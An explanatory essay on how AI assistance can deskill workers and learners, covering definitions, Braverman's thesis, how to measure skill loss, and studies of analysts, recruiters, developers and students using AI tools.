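# Deskilling from AI assistance: how easier tasks can move problem-solving skill from workers to systems

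## What deskilling means and how it can be measured

Deskilling can mean either that a job comes to require less skill or that the people who do it become less skilled. Sociologists and economists argued about the first meaning for decades before chatbots existed. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, has made the second a subject of debate too, because it can do part of the thinking in office work, medicine and programming.

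Suppose an analyst at an investment firm writes reports on mutual funds, and the firm brings in an AI tool to draft them. The reports become clearer and arrive a day sooner. After a year, the firm can't tell from the reports how well the analyst would write one alone. The analyst may have learned a lot from reading good drafts, or may have forgotten how to work out why a fund did badly because the tool always supplied the reason.

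Three questions about this analyst are easily confused: whether the analyst does better with the tool, whether the analyst now does worse without it, and, if so, whether that matters. Better performance with the tool doesn't answer the other two questions, and a decline without it may well not matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which can be valuable without teaching anyone arithmetic.

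### Five terms

Job deskilling is a change in a job so that it requires less skill or a narrower range of skills. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) reviews an experiment in which 50 non-programmers copied a web page with the help of a language model. About 95% of them finished in roughly the time that professional programmers took. With the model, copying the page no longer required a programmer, even though the programmers' own skills had not changed.

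Skill loss occurs when a person who once had a skill becomes less able to perform it without the tool. In an accounting case from the same review, a company's accountants had come to rely on highly automated software. When the company replaced it with a less automated package, they could not carry out one of their own accounting processes.

Never-skilling means failing to learn a skill because a tool did the work the person would have learned it from. A trainee doctor who always gets a list of possible diagnoses from an AI system may never learn to draw one up.

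Mis-skilling is learning the tool's errors. If an AI system keeps misreading one kind of rash, a medical trainee who uses it may learn to misread it too. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, list this among the risks of AI in medical training. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers about clinical cases. This shows only an opportunity for mis-skilling, because a student who misses an error once has not yet learned it.

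Upskilling is a lasting gain in what a person can do without the tool. For example, an analyst might learn a better way to explain risk from the tool's drafts and keep using that method without the tool. Many writers on work instead use the word to mean that a job comes to demand more skill. Crowston and Bolici mention a paper mill where automation put operators in charge of more of the process and gave them some of their managers' duties. This is the reverse of job deskilling, but it doesn't show what an individual operator can do when the machinery stops.

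Any of the five can happen without the others. The clearest case is in customer support, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and most of the benefit went to the less experienced. Crowston and Bolici count this as deskilling because workers need less skill to perform well. But when the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. So the job seems to have required less skill while the agents gained some.

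Workers can also lose a skill that their job still requires, as when a doctor becomes worse at spotting lesions after months of AI prompts. In never-skilling, novices never acquire the skill, so no individual loses it, but a firm can still run short of it as older staff retire. An expert can pick up one of the tool's errors without losing any other ability. A job can also be deskilled without losing a task. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) gives a framework in which a task can remain while the proficiency it requires falls or rises, depending partly on whether the employer uses the productivity gain to lower requirements or to increase output.

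Workers' own reports are hard to interpret without these distinctions. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of AI in hiring, a recruiter told interviewers, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." This fear was most common among junior staff. The recruiter's statement could reflect skill loss, never-skilling, or low confidence in someone who would manage well without the tool.

### Braverman's thesis

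The American political economist Harry Braverman (1974) made the best-known case for job deskilling in *The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century*. He based it on his reading of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who began developing "scientific management" in the 1880s. Taylor saw that machinists understood their trade better than their managers did and could therefore hold down the pace of work. In Braverman's account, Taylor's remedy was for managers first to collect workers' craft knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulae. Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop", and he wanted a planning department to do it instead. Managers could then use their monopoly of this knowledge to give each worker written instructions for the task, the method and the time allowed.

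Braverman considered the separation of conception from execution central to deskilling. One group works out what to do and how, and another carries it out. He thought this applied to mental work as much as manual work, since managers could divide office work in the same way.

The AI assistant in the support centre fits the first part of this account rather well, because its developers trained it on successful conversations and it learned the habits of the best agents. The rest fits less well, because Braverman's managers kept the knowledge from workers, while the assistant passed it on to novices as suggestions. Judging by the outages, the novices retained some of it.

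The main objection to Braverman is that new technology also creates skilled work. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, reports that professional and technical workers rose from 4% of the American workforce in 1900 to 16% in 2000, while machine operatives and labourers outside farming fell from 26% to 12%. Braverman had anticipated such data and argued that census categories leave out farm workers' skills, class factory hands as "semi-skilled" merely because they work with machines, and miss the loss of skill within the crafts. Adler grants these criticisms some truth but finds it very hard to reconcile the shift with deskilling across the whole workforce. He adds that studies with independent measures of skill mostly found a modest upward trend. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, had read the aggregate studies as showing little net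 change, with much sharper moves up and down within particular sectors. Both readings count against Braverman's general claim, though some jobs may still have lost a great deal of skill.

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* that automation can raise or lower the expertise that a job's remaining tasks require. The direction seems to depend on which tasks the machine takes over. Their example of a rise is bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Computers took over many of the simpler tasks in these jobs between 1980 and 2018, while employment fell by a third and real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Autor and other colleagues have also argued that technology and public investment create new kinds of work, which pay a premium because few people yet have the expertise, as MIT Stone Center's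 *What makes new work different from more work?* explains.

All of this evidence concerns jobs. A bookkeeper's higher wage shows what employers will pay for, but not whether the bookkeeper could still balance a ledger by hand.

### Why scores with the tool cannot show skill loss

A worker's score with an AI tool depends on both the person and the tool. If the worker accepts the tool's drafts unchanged, the score measures only the tool, and a highly skilled analyst would score the same as one who had lost those skills. Something close to this happened in a 2023 writing experiment by Noy and Zhang, which Crowston and Bolici also review. Professionals with access to ChatGPT wrote faster and better, but they mostly used its text with little or no editing, so the improvement, though real, is very weak evidence of how well they write themselves.

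Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which is what remains once the support has gone, and one can improve while the other declines. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) points to research in which conditions that made learning more effortful also strengthened memory and the ability to apply what was learned elsewhere. An assistant that removes the effort may therefore improve a worker's performance on the current task while reducing what the worker learns from it.

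Two puzzle experiments suggest that assisted scores can be a poor guide to unaided skill. Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave people board-game positions to play with an AI assistant and then similar ones to play alone. The researchers had given the assistant the best next move, and players could get it by asking, so they could score well with very little thought. Players who directly asked for solutions tended to do somewhat worse alone (a correlation of −0.22), while those who put their own reasoning into words tended to do better (+0.36). Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order. Some people could request hints in the middle phase. When the researchers used results from that phase to predict final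 unaided performance, they overestimated the hint users and underestimated everyone else.

Taking the tool away for an afternoon is a better test, but it still doesn't measure skill loss. In Trattner's data on judging health claims, people who saw the AI's verdict first were right 88.6% of the time with the assistant and 69.2% without it. (The assisted claims all came first, so fatigue may account for some of the gap.) Such a gap mainly reflects what the tool adds, because even someone whose own ability had not changed in years would score lower without a good tool. Measuring skill loss requires comparing what people can do unaided now with what they could have done unaided had they never used the tool.

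### A test that can

To make that comparison, a researcher needs an unassisted score from before workers start using the tool, another from some time after they stop, and a group of similar workers who don't use it. The table applies this to the investment firm, with all numbers invented for illustration.

| Average report score (out of 100) | Analysts given the tool | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
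| With the tool, first month | 78 | – |
| With the tool, sixth month | 86 | – |
| Without the tool, before it arrives | 70 | 70 |
| Without the tool, the day after withdrawal | 58 | 71 |
| Without the tool, four weeks later | 63 | 71 |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would report an eight-point gain and miss the loss in unaided performance. The same analysts score 12 points below their starting level when they work unaided on the day after withdrawal, and they are still 7 points below it four weeks later. The comparison group gained one point over the same period, so the estimated lasting effect is (63 − 70) − (71 − 70) = −8 points.

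The early unassisted score is the easiest part of the measurement for a firm to miss. Without it, nobody can tell an analyst who lost a skill from one who never had it, and a firm that installs the tool first cannot go back and collect it. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". A firm without a baseline may not be able to detect the loss even then.

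The comparison group accounts for other changes over those months, such as harder funds to report on. Researchers should assign the tool at random, because people who choose it may differ from the start. A before-and-after comparison, like that in the best-known colonoscopy study, cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes over the same period.

Whether a result shows a loss of skill also depends on what the comparison group does. Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Practising with AI was then no better than practising without it, but ten points better than not practising. If the AI group had scored 65%, they would have learned less than the people who practised without AI, but it would be wrong to say that they had lost skill.

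The delay is meant to separate lasting skill loss from temporary disruption. People who have just lost a familiar tool may do badly for a while because they still work as if they had it. Greengrass gives the example of a clinician used to step-by-step prompts who keeps reasoning one step at a time when the prompts stop, instead of planning ahead. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the delayed test, with longer follow-ups for professional use, since a test after one week cannot show whether effects last for months. Researchers also need to decide what people do in the interval. If the analysts in the table spent those four weeks writing reports by hand, their rise from 58 to 63 may reflect relearning.

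The test items should be new so that they don't measure memory for old answers, and the before and after versions should be equally hard. Measuring mis-skilling also requires a tool that is sometimes wrong, so that researchers can see whether people later repeat its mistakes. Wu and colleagues used simulated help that was always correct, and Trattner's assistant also showed only correct verdicts, so neither experiment could have detected mis-skilling.

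Experiments so far tend to have only some of these parts. In the reading-comprehension experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost their AI help solved 76% of the test problems, against 89% in the control group. Random assignment makes it likely that the AI caused the difference, but the test came immediately, so the result could be a temporary disruption. Wu and colleagues tested 124 people before and after and included a group without AI, but also had no delay. Average performance rose in every group, by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute without AI and by 1.32 where hints carried little penalty. The evidence for that difference is statistically weak, and a real difference would mean slower learning, which is closer to never-skilling than to skill loss.

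In Trattner's study, 474 of 552 American adults came back after a median of eight days to judge claims they had not seen before. But the study had no group that skipped the practice, and each phase used a different fixed set of claims, so it could not show whether anyone's ability had risen or fallen.

Deskilling is even harder to measure in workplaces. A hospital cannot stop using a helpful tool on real patients just to test how staff perform without it, and Trattner recommends simulations or past cases for such settings. Outages like those at the support centre offer a rare chance to observe unassisted work with real customers, but they come without warning and usually end long before anyone could run a delayed test.

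## Why the work feels easier and who then solves the problem

An analyst who uses an AI tool still hands in a forecast, but may have done very little of the thinking behind it. Suppose the investment firm wants to know how many heat pumps German households will buy next year. This invented example splits the job into roughly six steps and shows who does each one when the analyst works alone, when an AI tool gives hints, and when it gives the answer.

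| Step | Analyst alone | AI gives hints | AI gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Analyst decides whether to count units or revenue | Analyst, after a question about what the forecast is for | Tool, wherever the request is vague |
| Recalling knowledge | Analyst remembers that a subsidy ends in June | Analyst, after a reminder to consider policy changes | Tool |
| Choosing a method | Analyst starts from the number of old boilers due for replacement | Analyst, after seeing two possible methods | Tool |
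| Executing it | Analyst builds the spreadsheet | Analyst | Tool |
| Spotting errors | Analyst notices that some sales appear twice | Analyst, after a warning that the total looks high | Tool, unless the analyst checks |
| Judging the result | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst, or nobody |

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental operation, such as recall or calculation, to something outside one's head. The analyst working alone already offloads some work, since the spreadsheet adds up the columns. Hints help the analyst notice the subsidy, but the analyst still has to work out how its end will affect sales. When the tool writes the forecast, the analyst makes only the final judgement. That judgement is harder than before, because an analyst who didn't choose the method may not realise that there was a choice, or that the result depends on the June date.

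In board-game experiments by Siyan and colleagues, some people asked the assistant for moves and others worked out their own. One Othello player opened with "Where?!", typed "now?" four more times and finished the conversation in 68 seconds. That player narrowly won with the assistant, then scored below the median alone. Another player gave a reason for each proposed move, so the assistant could correct a misunderstanding about diagonal captures. This player won the assisted game and tied for the best unaided score. A third never asked for a move, lost badly with the assistant, tied for the same top score alone, and called the assistant unhelpful. The researchers picked these players as extreme cases, but across the whole group, people who asked for solutions more often also tended to do better in the assisted game (a correlation of +0.38) and worse later.

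The kind of help players got depended partly on how they asked. When the researchers rewrote real messages as direct requests for the next move and left the rest of the conversation unchanged, the assistant gave direct answers more often. Players who offered their own idea, by naming a square and asking whether it was good, often got a direct answer too.

### What office workers report

Office workers mostly say that AI makes the thinking in their jobs easier. The fullest evidence comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real uses, ideally one for creating something, one for handling information and one for getting advice. The researchers removed vague and duplicate cases, which left 936 examples.

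For each example, respondents first said whether they had done any critical thinking, which could include setting a goal, refining a prompt or checking the output. They said yes for 555 examples, about 59%. They then compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI, all taken from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. The scale ran from "much less effort" (−2) to "much more effort" (+2). The percentages below leave out examples in which the respondent thought the activity irrelevant.

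| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% |

The more confident workers were that the AI could do a task, the less likely they were to report thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with about half the odds (a coefficient of −0.69). Workers' confidence in their own ability had the opposite association. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI went with about 30% higher odds (+0.26), and confidence in evaluating the AI's output had a similar association (+0.31).

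Reported effort followed much the same pattern. Workers who trusted the AI with the task reported less effort in five of the six activities, and the difference was largest in evaluation. Those confident in themselves reported slightly more effort in applying knowledge and in evaluation, perhaps because they steered and checked the tool more.

The written answers suggest that the remaining effort in recalling and understanding moved from gathering information to verifying it. One lawyer had to check the laws that ChatGPT supplied because it tended to invent material that supported the lawyer's argument. In applying knowledge, effort seems to have moved from solving the problem to fitting the AI's answer into existing work. One programmer found that adapting the generated code took more effort than writing it would have. For the other three activities, Lee and colleagues describe a move from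 doing the task to "stewardship", in which the worker directs the tool, assesses what it produces and remains responsible for the result.

Stewardship can be demanding, but it gives little practice in some of the steps it replaces. An analyst who reviews forecasts, for example, gets little practice in choosing a forecasting method. Many workers also lack the time or knowledge for good stewardship. In the survey, 58 people described difficulty inspecting AI responses, and 44 said they had no time for critical thinking. One sales representative had a daily quota to meet and used AI to avoid spending time pondering.

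A pilot study at a German institute suggests how poorly people can check answers. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and staff four mathematical problems of increasing complexity. On the hardest, fewer than half of the answers were right, and participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The study had at most 36 people in each round and no group without AI, so the overconfidence may be unrelated to AI.

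Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's skill, and they acknowledge that "less effort" could mean several things. A worker may do the same thinking with better support, hand the thinking to the tool, or think less. Some respondents also seem to have confused an easier task with easier critical thinking.

The correlations are just as hard to interpret. Trusting the AI might make people careless, but people who have checked it many times and found it reliable might sensibly trust it more and check it less. More than 70% of the respondents were under 35 and all were regular users, so the figures may not hold for older staff or for people who avoid the tools.

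### When novices catch up with experts

Crowston and Bolici model which tasks still benefit from expertise when a worker shares them with an AI system. The worker assesses the task, gives the system an input, evaluates the output, and then accepts it, edits it or tries again. Knowledge of the subject can help at each step, as can knowledge of how to prompt the system if the worker writes the prompts.

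The model predicts a levelling effect when the input comes ready-made and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing. A novice can then do about as well as an expert, which is job deskilling. When workers have to write their own prompts, or evaluate and repair the output, the model predicts a multiplier effect, in which experts gain more than novices and the gap between them widens.

The support-centre assistant fits the first prediction. It took its input from the customer's chat, and the agent only had to decide whether a suggestion suited the problem. A trial of software that proposed billing codes for medical records fits the second prediction. Experienced coders gained the most because they could dismiss wrong codes faster.

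The review also covers a study of 97 mutual fund analysts, half of whom had access to an algorithm that rated funds and listed the factors behind each rating. Analysts who had the algorithm made better recommendations in simple cases but wrote worse explanations. Junior analysts had the most trouble because they found it hard to work the algorithm's factors into their own reasoning.

Crowston and Bolici also find that a job can demand more skill when a system completely takes over a routine step. In one experiment, an AI system made the first calls to possible credit-card customers and passed the interested ones to human sales agents. The agents were left with the part of the job where skill mattered most, making the sale, and did it without AI help. The best agents were 2.8 times as likely to succeed as the worst.

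The evidence for the model is stronger on evaluating and editing than on prompting. Crowston and Bolici found no study in which better prompting gave experienced workers an advantage. Even when consultants and programmers could prompt fairly freely, the less skilled or less experienced seemed to gain more. The difference among programmers was statistically weak, however.

The model also concerns performance with the tool. Crowston and Bolici leave open whether novices who use such a system eventually learn the task or never need to. The model is most useful here for showing which steps a worker still practises.

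A better system can also lead people to do less of the work themselves. In one of the reviewed experiments, expert recruiters with a less accurate system were more likely to read job applications carefully, and they judged applicants more accurately than recruiters with a better system.

### Recruiters who feel in control

The interviews in *Resume-ing Control* show something similar in everyday work. The researchers spoke to 22 American recruiters in late 2025, and most felt that they made the hiring decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. But AI tools often wrote the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and then summarised the interviews. The researchers call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shaped what recruiters considered before they chose anyone.

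One recruiter said she could move the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent on to interviews "almost blindly", and she still felt in control because she was responsible for the bot. Another found that his team had used an AI-written rubric without noticing an item that didn't belong. In terms of the forecast, such recruiters still did the last step themselves but left much of the first to AI.

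Some had also become reluctant to do the older work by hand. "I'm not going to read that," one chief executive said of résumés. "It's like you're reading a book." She therefore gets less practice at reviewing them, though she may not have lost the skill.

Junior recruiters had a different worry. The recruiter who spoke of being unable to work without ChatGPT wanted to avoid that situation. She had about a year's experience and was trying to become more independent in case she ever lost access. Any gap in her skills is more likely to come from never-skilling than from skill loss, because she has had little time to learn the job without AI. Another recruiter said she would know much more about the technologies she recruited for if she took a training course instead of reading out questions from ChatGPT.

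Others thought they had learned from using AI. One used ChatGPT to write complicated Excel formulas and asked it why they failed. She said she could now write a lookup formula by herself.

None of these recruiters took a test, so the interviews cannot show whether their skills rose or fell. The researchers found 19 of the 22 recruiters by messaging 560 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger views about AI than most.

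### Why ease is a poor guide to ability

People usually learn something about their own skill from the quality of their work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice with AI can produce an essay that looks like an expert's, so the writer can no longer learn much from it. AI also changes how hard the work feels, which might otherwise have been another clue.

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 836 American adults do short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article, either alone or with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With AI, people rated the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, but overall they took about as long as without it.

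A separate group of 401 people accurately predicted how long the work would take alone, but the AI-assisted work took almost a minute longer than they expected. The largest error was on a logic problem, where they expected AI to save more than two minutes but it added nearly two, because the model's answers were long and hard to follow. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake reduced effort for saved time. A newer model might save time, but people would still need something other than the feeling of ease to know that it had.

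People may not notice how often they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people who could use AI for simple tasks did so more often than stated preferences had suggested.

People also overrate the work they do with AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. They got about 13 right, three more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had got about 17. A second study of 452 people, which included a group without AI and paid participants for judging their scores accurately, found the same pattern. People who knew more about the technology were more confident but less accurate in judging their own performance.

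The weakest performers on such tests normally overestimate themselves most, which is called the Dunning–Kruger effect. When people used ChatGPT, this effect disappeared, and they overestimated their scores whether they had done well or badly. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release about the research, says most people sent only one prompt per question. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer, which gave them few chances to notice mistakes.

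This is good evidence that people misjudge what they achieve with the AI, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what they can do alone. Siyan and colleagues come closer to testing the latter. After playing Othello without help, people who had earlier used the assistant rated their success at 2.95 out of 7, against 2.51 for people who had never had it, though they did not play reliably better. The difference is small, and playing alone also seems to have corrected some people quickly. The player who kept typing "now?" rated their success at 6 after the assisted game and 1 after playing alone.

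Working without AI does not always correct people's overestimates of their own skill, though. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI later did worse in an unaided exam and did not recognise it. It also cites evidence that learners who practise with support tend to overestimate their understanding when tested without it. A worker who always uses AI has even less chance of finding out how well they would do without it.

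### From "it felt easier" to "skill was lost"

A worker who says that a task felt easier has not yet given anyone a reason to think that a skill has declined. The inference needs at least four further premises, and it assumes that the worker had the skill to begin with:

1. The tool took over part of the problem-solving, and not just typing or formatting.
2. The worker needed to practise that part to keep the skill.
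3. The worker did not get enough practice at it elsewhere.
4. Whatever the worker learned from the tool did not make up for the lost practice.

The first premise is often false. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people who pasted in the task's instructions instead of writing their own prompt reported slightly less effort, but typing less does not make anyone worse at analysis. Whether the second premise is true depends on the step. An analyst can stop formatting charts without becoming a worse forecaster, but one who goes years without choosing methods probably will become worse.

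A logic puzzle study by Wu and colleagues provides some evidence for the second premise. People who did more problem-solving on their own while AI was available improved more. But that result is about learning a skill, and a practised worker may need much less effort to keep one.

More effort does not always mean more learning. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared three ways for students to work with a language model. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a proportional rise in frustration. Explaining the material to their future selves took more work and mainly helped students judge their own understanding more accurately. A tool can therefore reduce some of the strain without removing the parts of the work that people learn from.

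Whether the third premise holds depends on what else the worker does. An analyst who lets AI forecast one market and forecasts five others by hand still gets plenty of practice. The risk of deskilling is greater if AI handles all the routine cases and leaves the worker only the rare, difficult ones. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. On the fourth premise, one worker surveyed by Lee and colleagues studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email and said that later emails needed less correction.

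The Othello experiment shows that a tool can help people a lot without making them worse, on average, when they later play alone. People with the assistant finished the first game with an average of 27 discs, against 22 for people without it. When everyone then played alone, the two groups differed by only a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. One short session was unlikely to weaken an established skill, so the result is weak evidence about years of use at work.

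Work can also feel hard when the worker hasn't solved the problem. An analyst can spend a tiring afternoon checking an AI's sources and rewriting its prose, and feel that the work was as hard as ever, without making a forecast.

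## How AI help can interfere with learning and persistence

An analyst who has made forecasts for ten years can leave one to an AI tool and still know how to make the next, but a new analyst may not, because beginners learn the job by doing it. Most experiments on what people can do after AI help cover a single session of learning or practice, so they are better evidence about never-skilling (failing to learn a skill in the first place) than about losing a skill.

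### Why effort, errors and feedback build skill

Suppose a student has to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The student rearranges the equation to find the slope, 2/3, and remembers that parallel lines have the same slope. The student can then use the slope and the point to write the new equation, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

A common mistake is to think the slope is 2 because 2 is the number in front of x. This gives y = 2x + 7, which passes through the right point but crosses the other line. A student who draws both lines, or whose teacher marks the answer wrong, has a reason to go back and find the mistake. A student who gets the right equation from an AI tool at the start has no such reason. That student may go on thinking the slope is 2, and the equation won't help with the next problem.

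The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s for conditions that make practice slower and less accurate but help people remember the material later and use it in new situations. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), Elizabeth and Robert Bjork recommend spacing practice out, mixing different kinds of problem, varying the conditions of practice, and trying to produce an answer before seeing it. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, and even a failed attempt can show learners what to look for in the correct answer. Learners miss these benefits when a tool gives them the answer before they have tried to produce it.

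A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. A student who doesn't know what a slope is will learn little from working alone on the line problem for half an hour, and will probably learn more from a hint or a worked example.

Wu and colleagues used logic puzzles that gave people plenty to learn from. After a first attempt at ordering the objects, players found out how many were in the right place but not which ones, so they had to work out where they had gone wrong. Some objects also had markings that went with particular positions, a pattern players could discover over several puzzles. A hint gave the position of one randomly chosen object, but not the reason for it.

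When everyone later worked without hints, people who had previously had easy access to them were about as accurate as people who had never had them, but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle (112 seconds against 92). The number of hints a person requested had no clear link with improvement after the researchers controlled for initial ability and the share of time spent working alone. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone tended to improve more, but participants chose how long to try before asking for a hint, and those who tried longer may have been more motivated from the start.

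### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less from a task when AI helps them. They did the research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Fifty-two developers worked on two tasks in Trio, a library for the Python programming language that none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once. In one task, developers wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the other, they retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant could see their code and write a complete solution on request. All the developers had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI.

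The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary from Anthropic. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The developers with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But AI did help people finish the second task. Everyone who had it finished, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time.

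The quiz gap was largest on debugging (finding and diagnosing faults in code). Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap, but their screen recordings suggest a reason. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI. Some errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as leaving out the keyword that makes the program wait for a function to finish. A developer who fixes this alone has to learn when the keyword is needed, which the quiz covered.

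People learn nothing useful from other errors. In a pilot with 20 people, developers without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format text. Only 60% of them finished both tasks, compared with 90% of those with AI, who were also clearly faster. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, and most of the difference in speed disappeared. AI may therefore have saved some of the time in the pilot by removing difficulties unrelated to Trio, which is a good use of AI for a learner. The pilot's AI group still did much worse on the quiz.

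The developers used the assistant in very different ways. From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six patterns.

| How developers used the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
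| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Weighted by group size, scores for the 12 developers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as for the developers without AI. Scores for the 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. The developers who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest, so time on the task did not guarantee learning. Typing the code did not guarantee it either, since developers who copied out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

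Shen and Tamkin's results don't show that asking the right questions makes AI harmless to learning. They randomly assigned access to the assistant, but the developers chose how to use it. Someone who already understood how programs run several jobs at once may have been happy to write the code and ask only about Trio's concepts, and would probably have scored well anyway. The highest average score also comes from only two people.

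Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The developers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that even experienced programmers can miss out on learning a new tool when they use AI.

The developers took the quiz minutes after coding, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. They also had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had required it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which write and run code with much less input from the user. The developers in their study still had to think of questions to ask, and some spent several minutes on a single one.

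In the first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway. The researchers then switched to another recruiting platform and checked the screen recordings.

### Better practice scores and worse exams

Teachers at a high school in Turkey set the parallel-line problem above as part of an experiment by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students took part over four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

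The researchers varied only how the classes practiced. Some used their books and notes, some had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that was much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had a guided tutor built on the same model that gave hints but withheld the full solution. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores of students without AI and the estimated effect of each tool. The other scores in this table are calculated from those figures.

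| Average score (out of 100) | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower (5.4 points out of 100) than students who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as those students. In the same relative terms, the developers' fall from 67 to 50 would be about 25%.

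During practice, both tools narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students, much as AI often does between workers, but this did not last into the exam. Students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

The researchers asked the chatbot the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students might have learned its mistakes, a problem called mis-skilling, so Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems when the chatbot tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. Its faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems.

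Copying seems a better explanation. Students know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had read the chatbot's solutions, they should have caught its arithmetic errors more easily than its faulty reasoning. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. In most conversations, students asked the chatbot for the answer or repeated the question. Practice scores also counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to want the answer quickly.

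If copying caused the harm, a more accurate chatbot would not prevent it. Current models would get many more of these problems right, so practice scores would rise and students would have even less reason to do the work themselves.

The guided tutor's result is harder to explain because the tutor differed from the chatbot in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but the tutor produced no gain on the exam.

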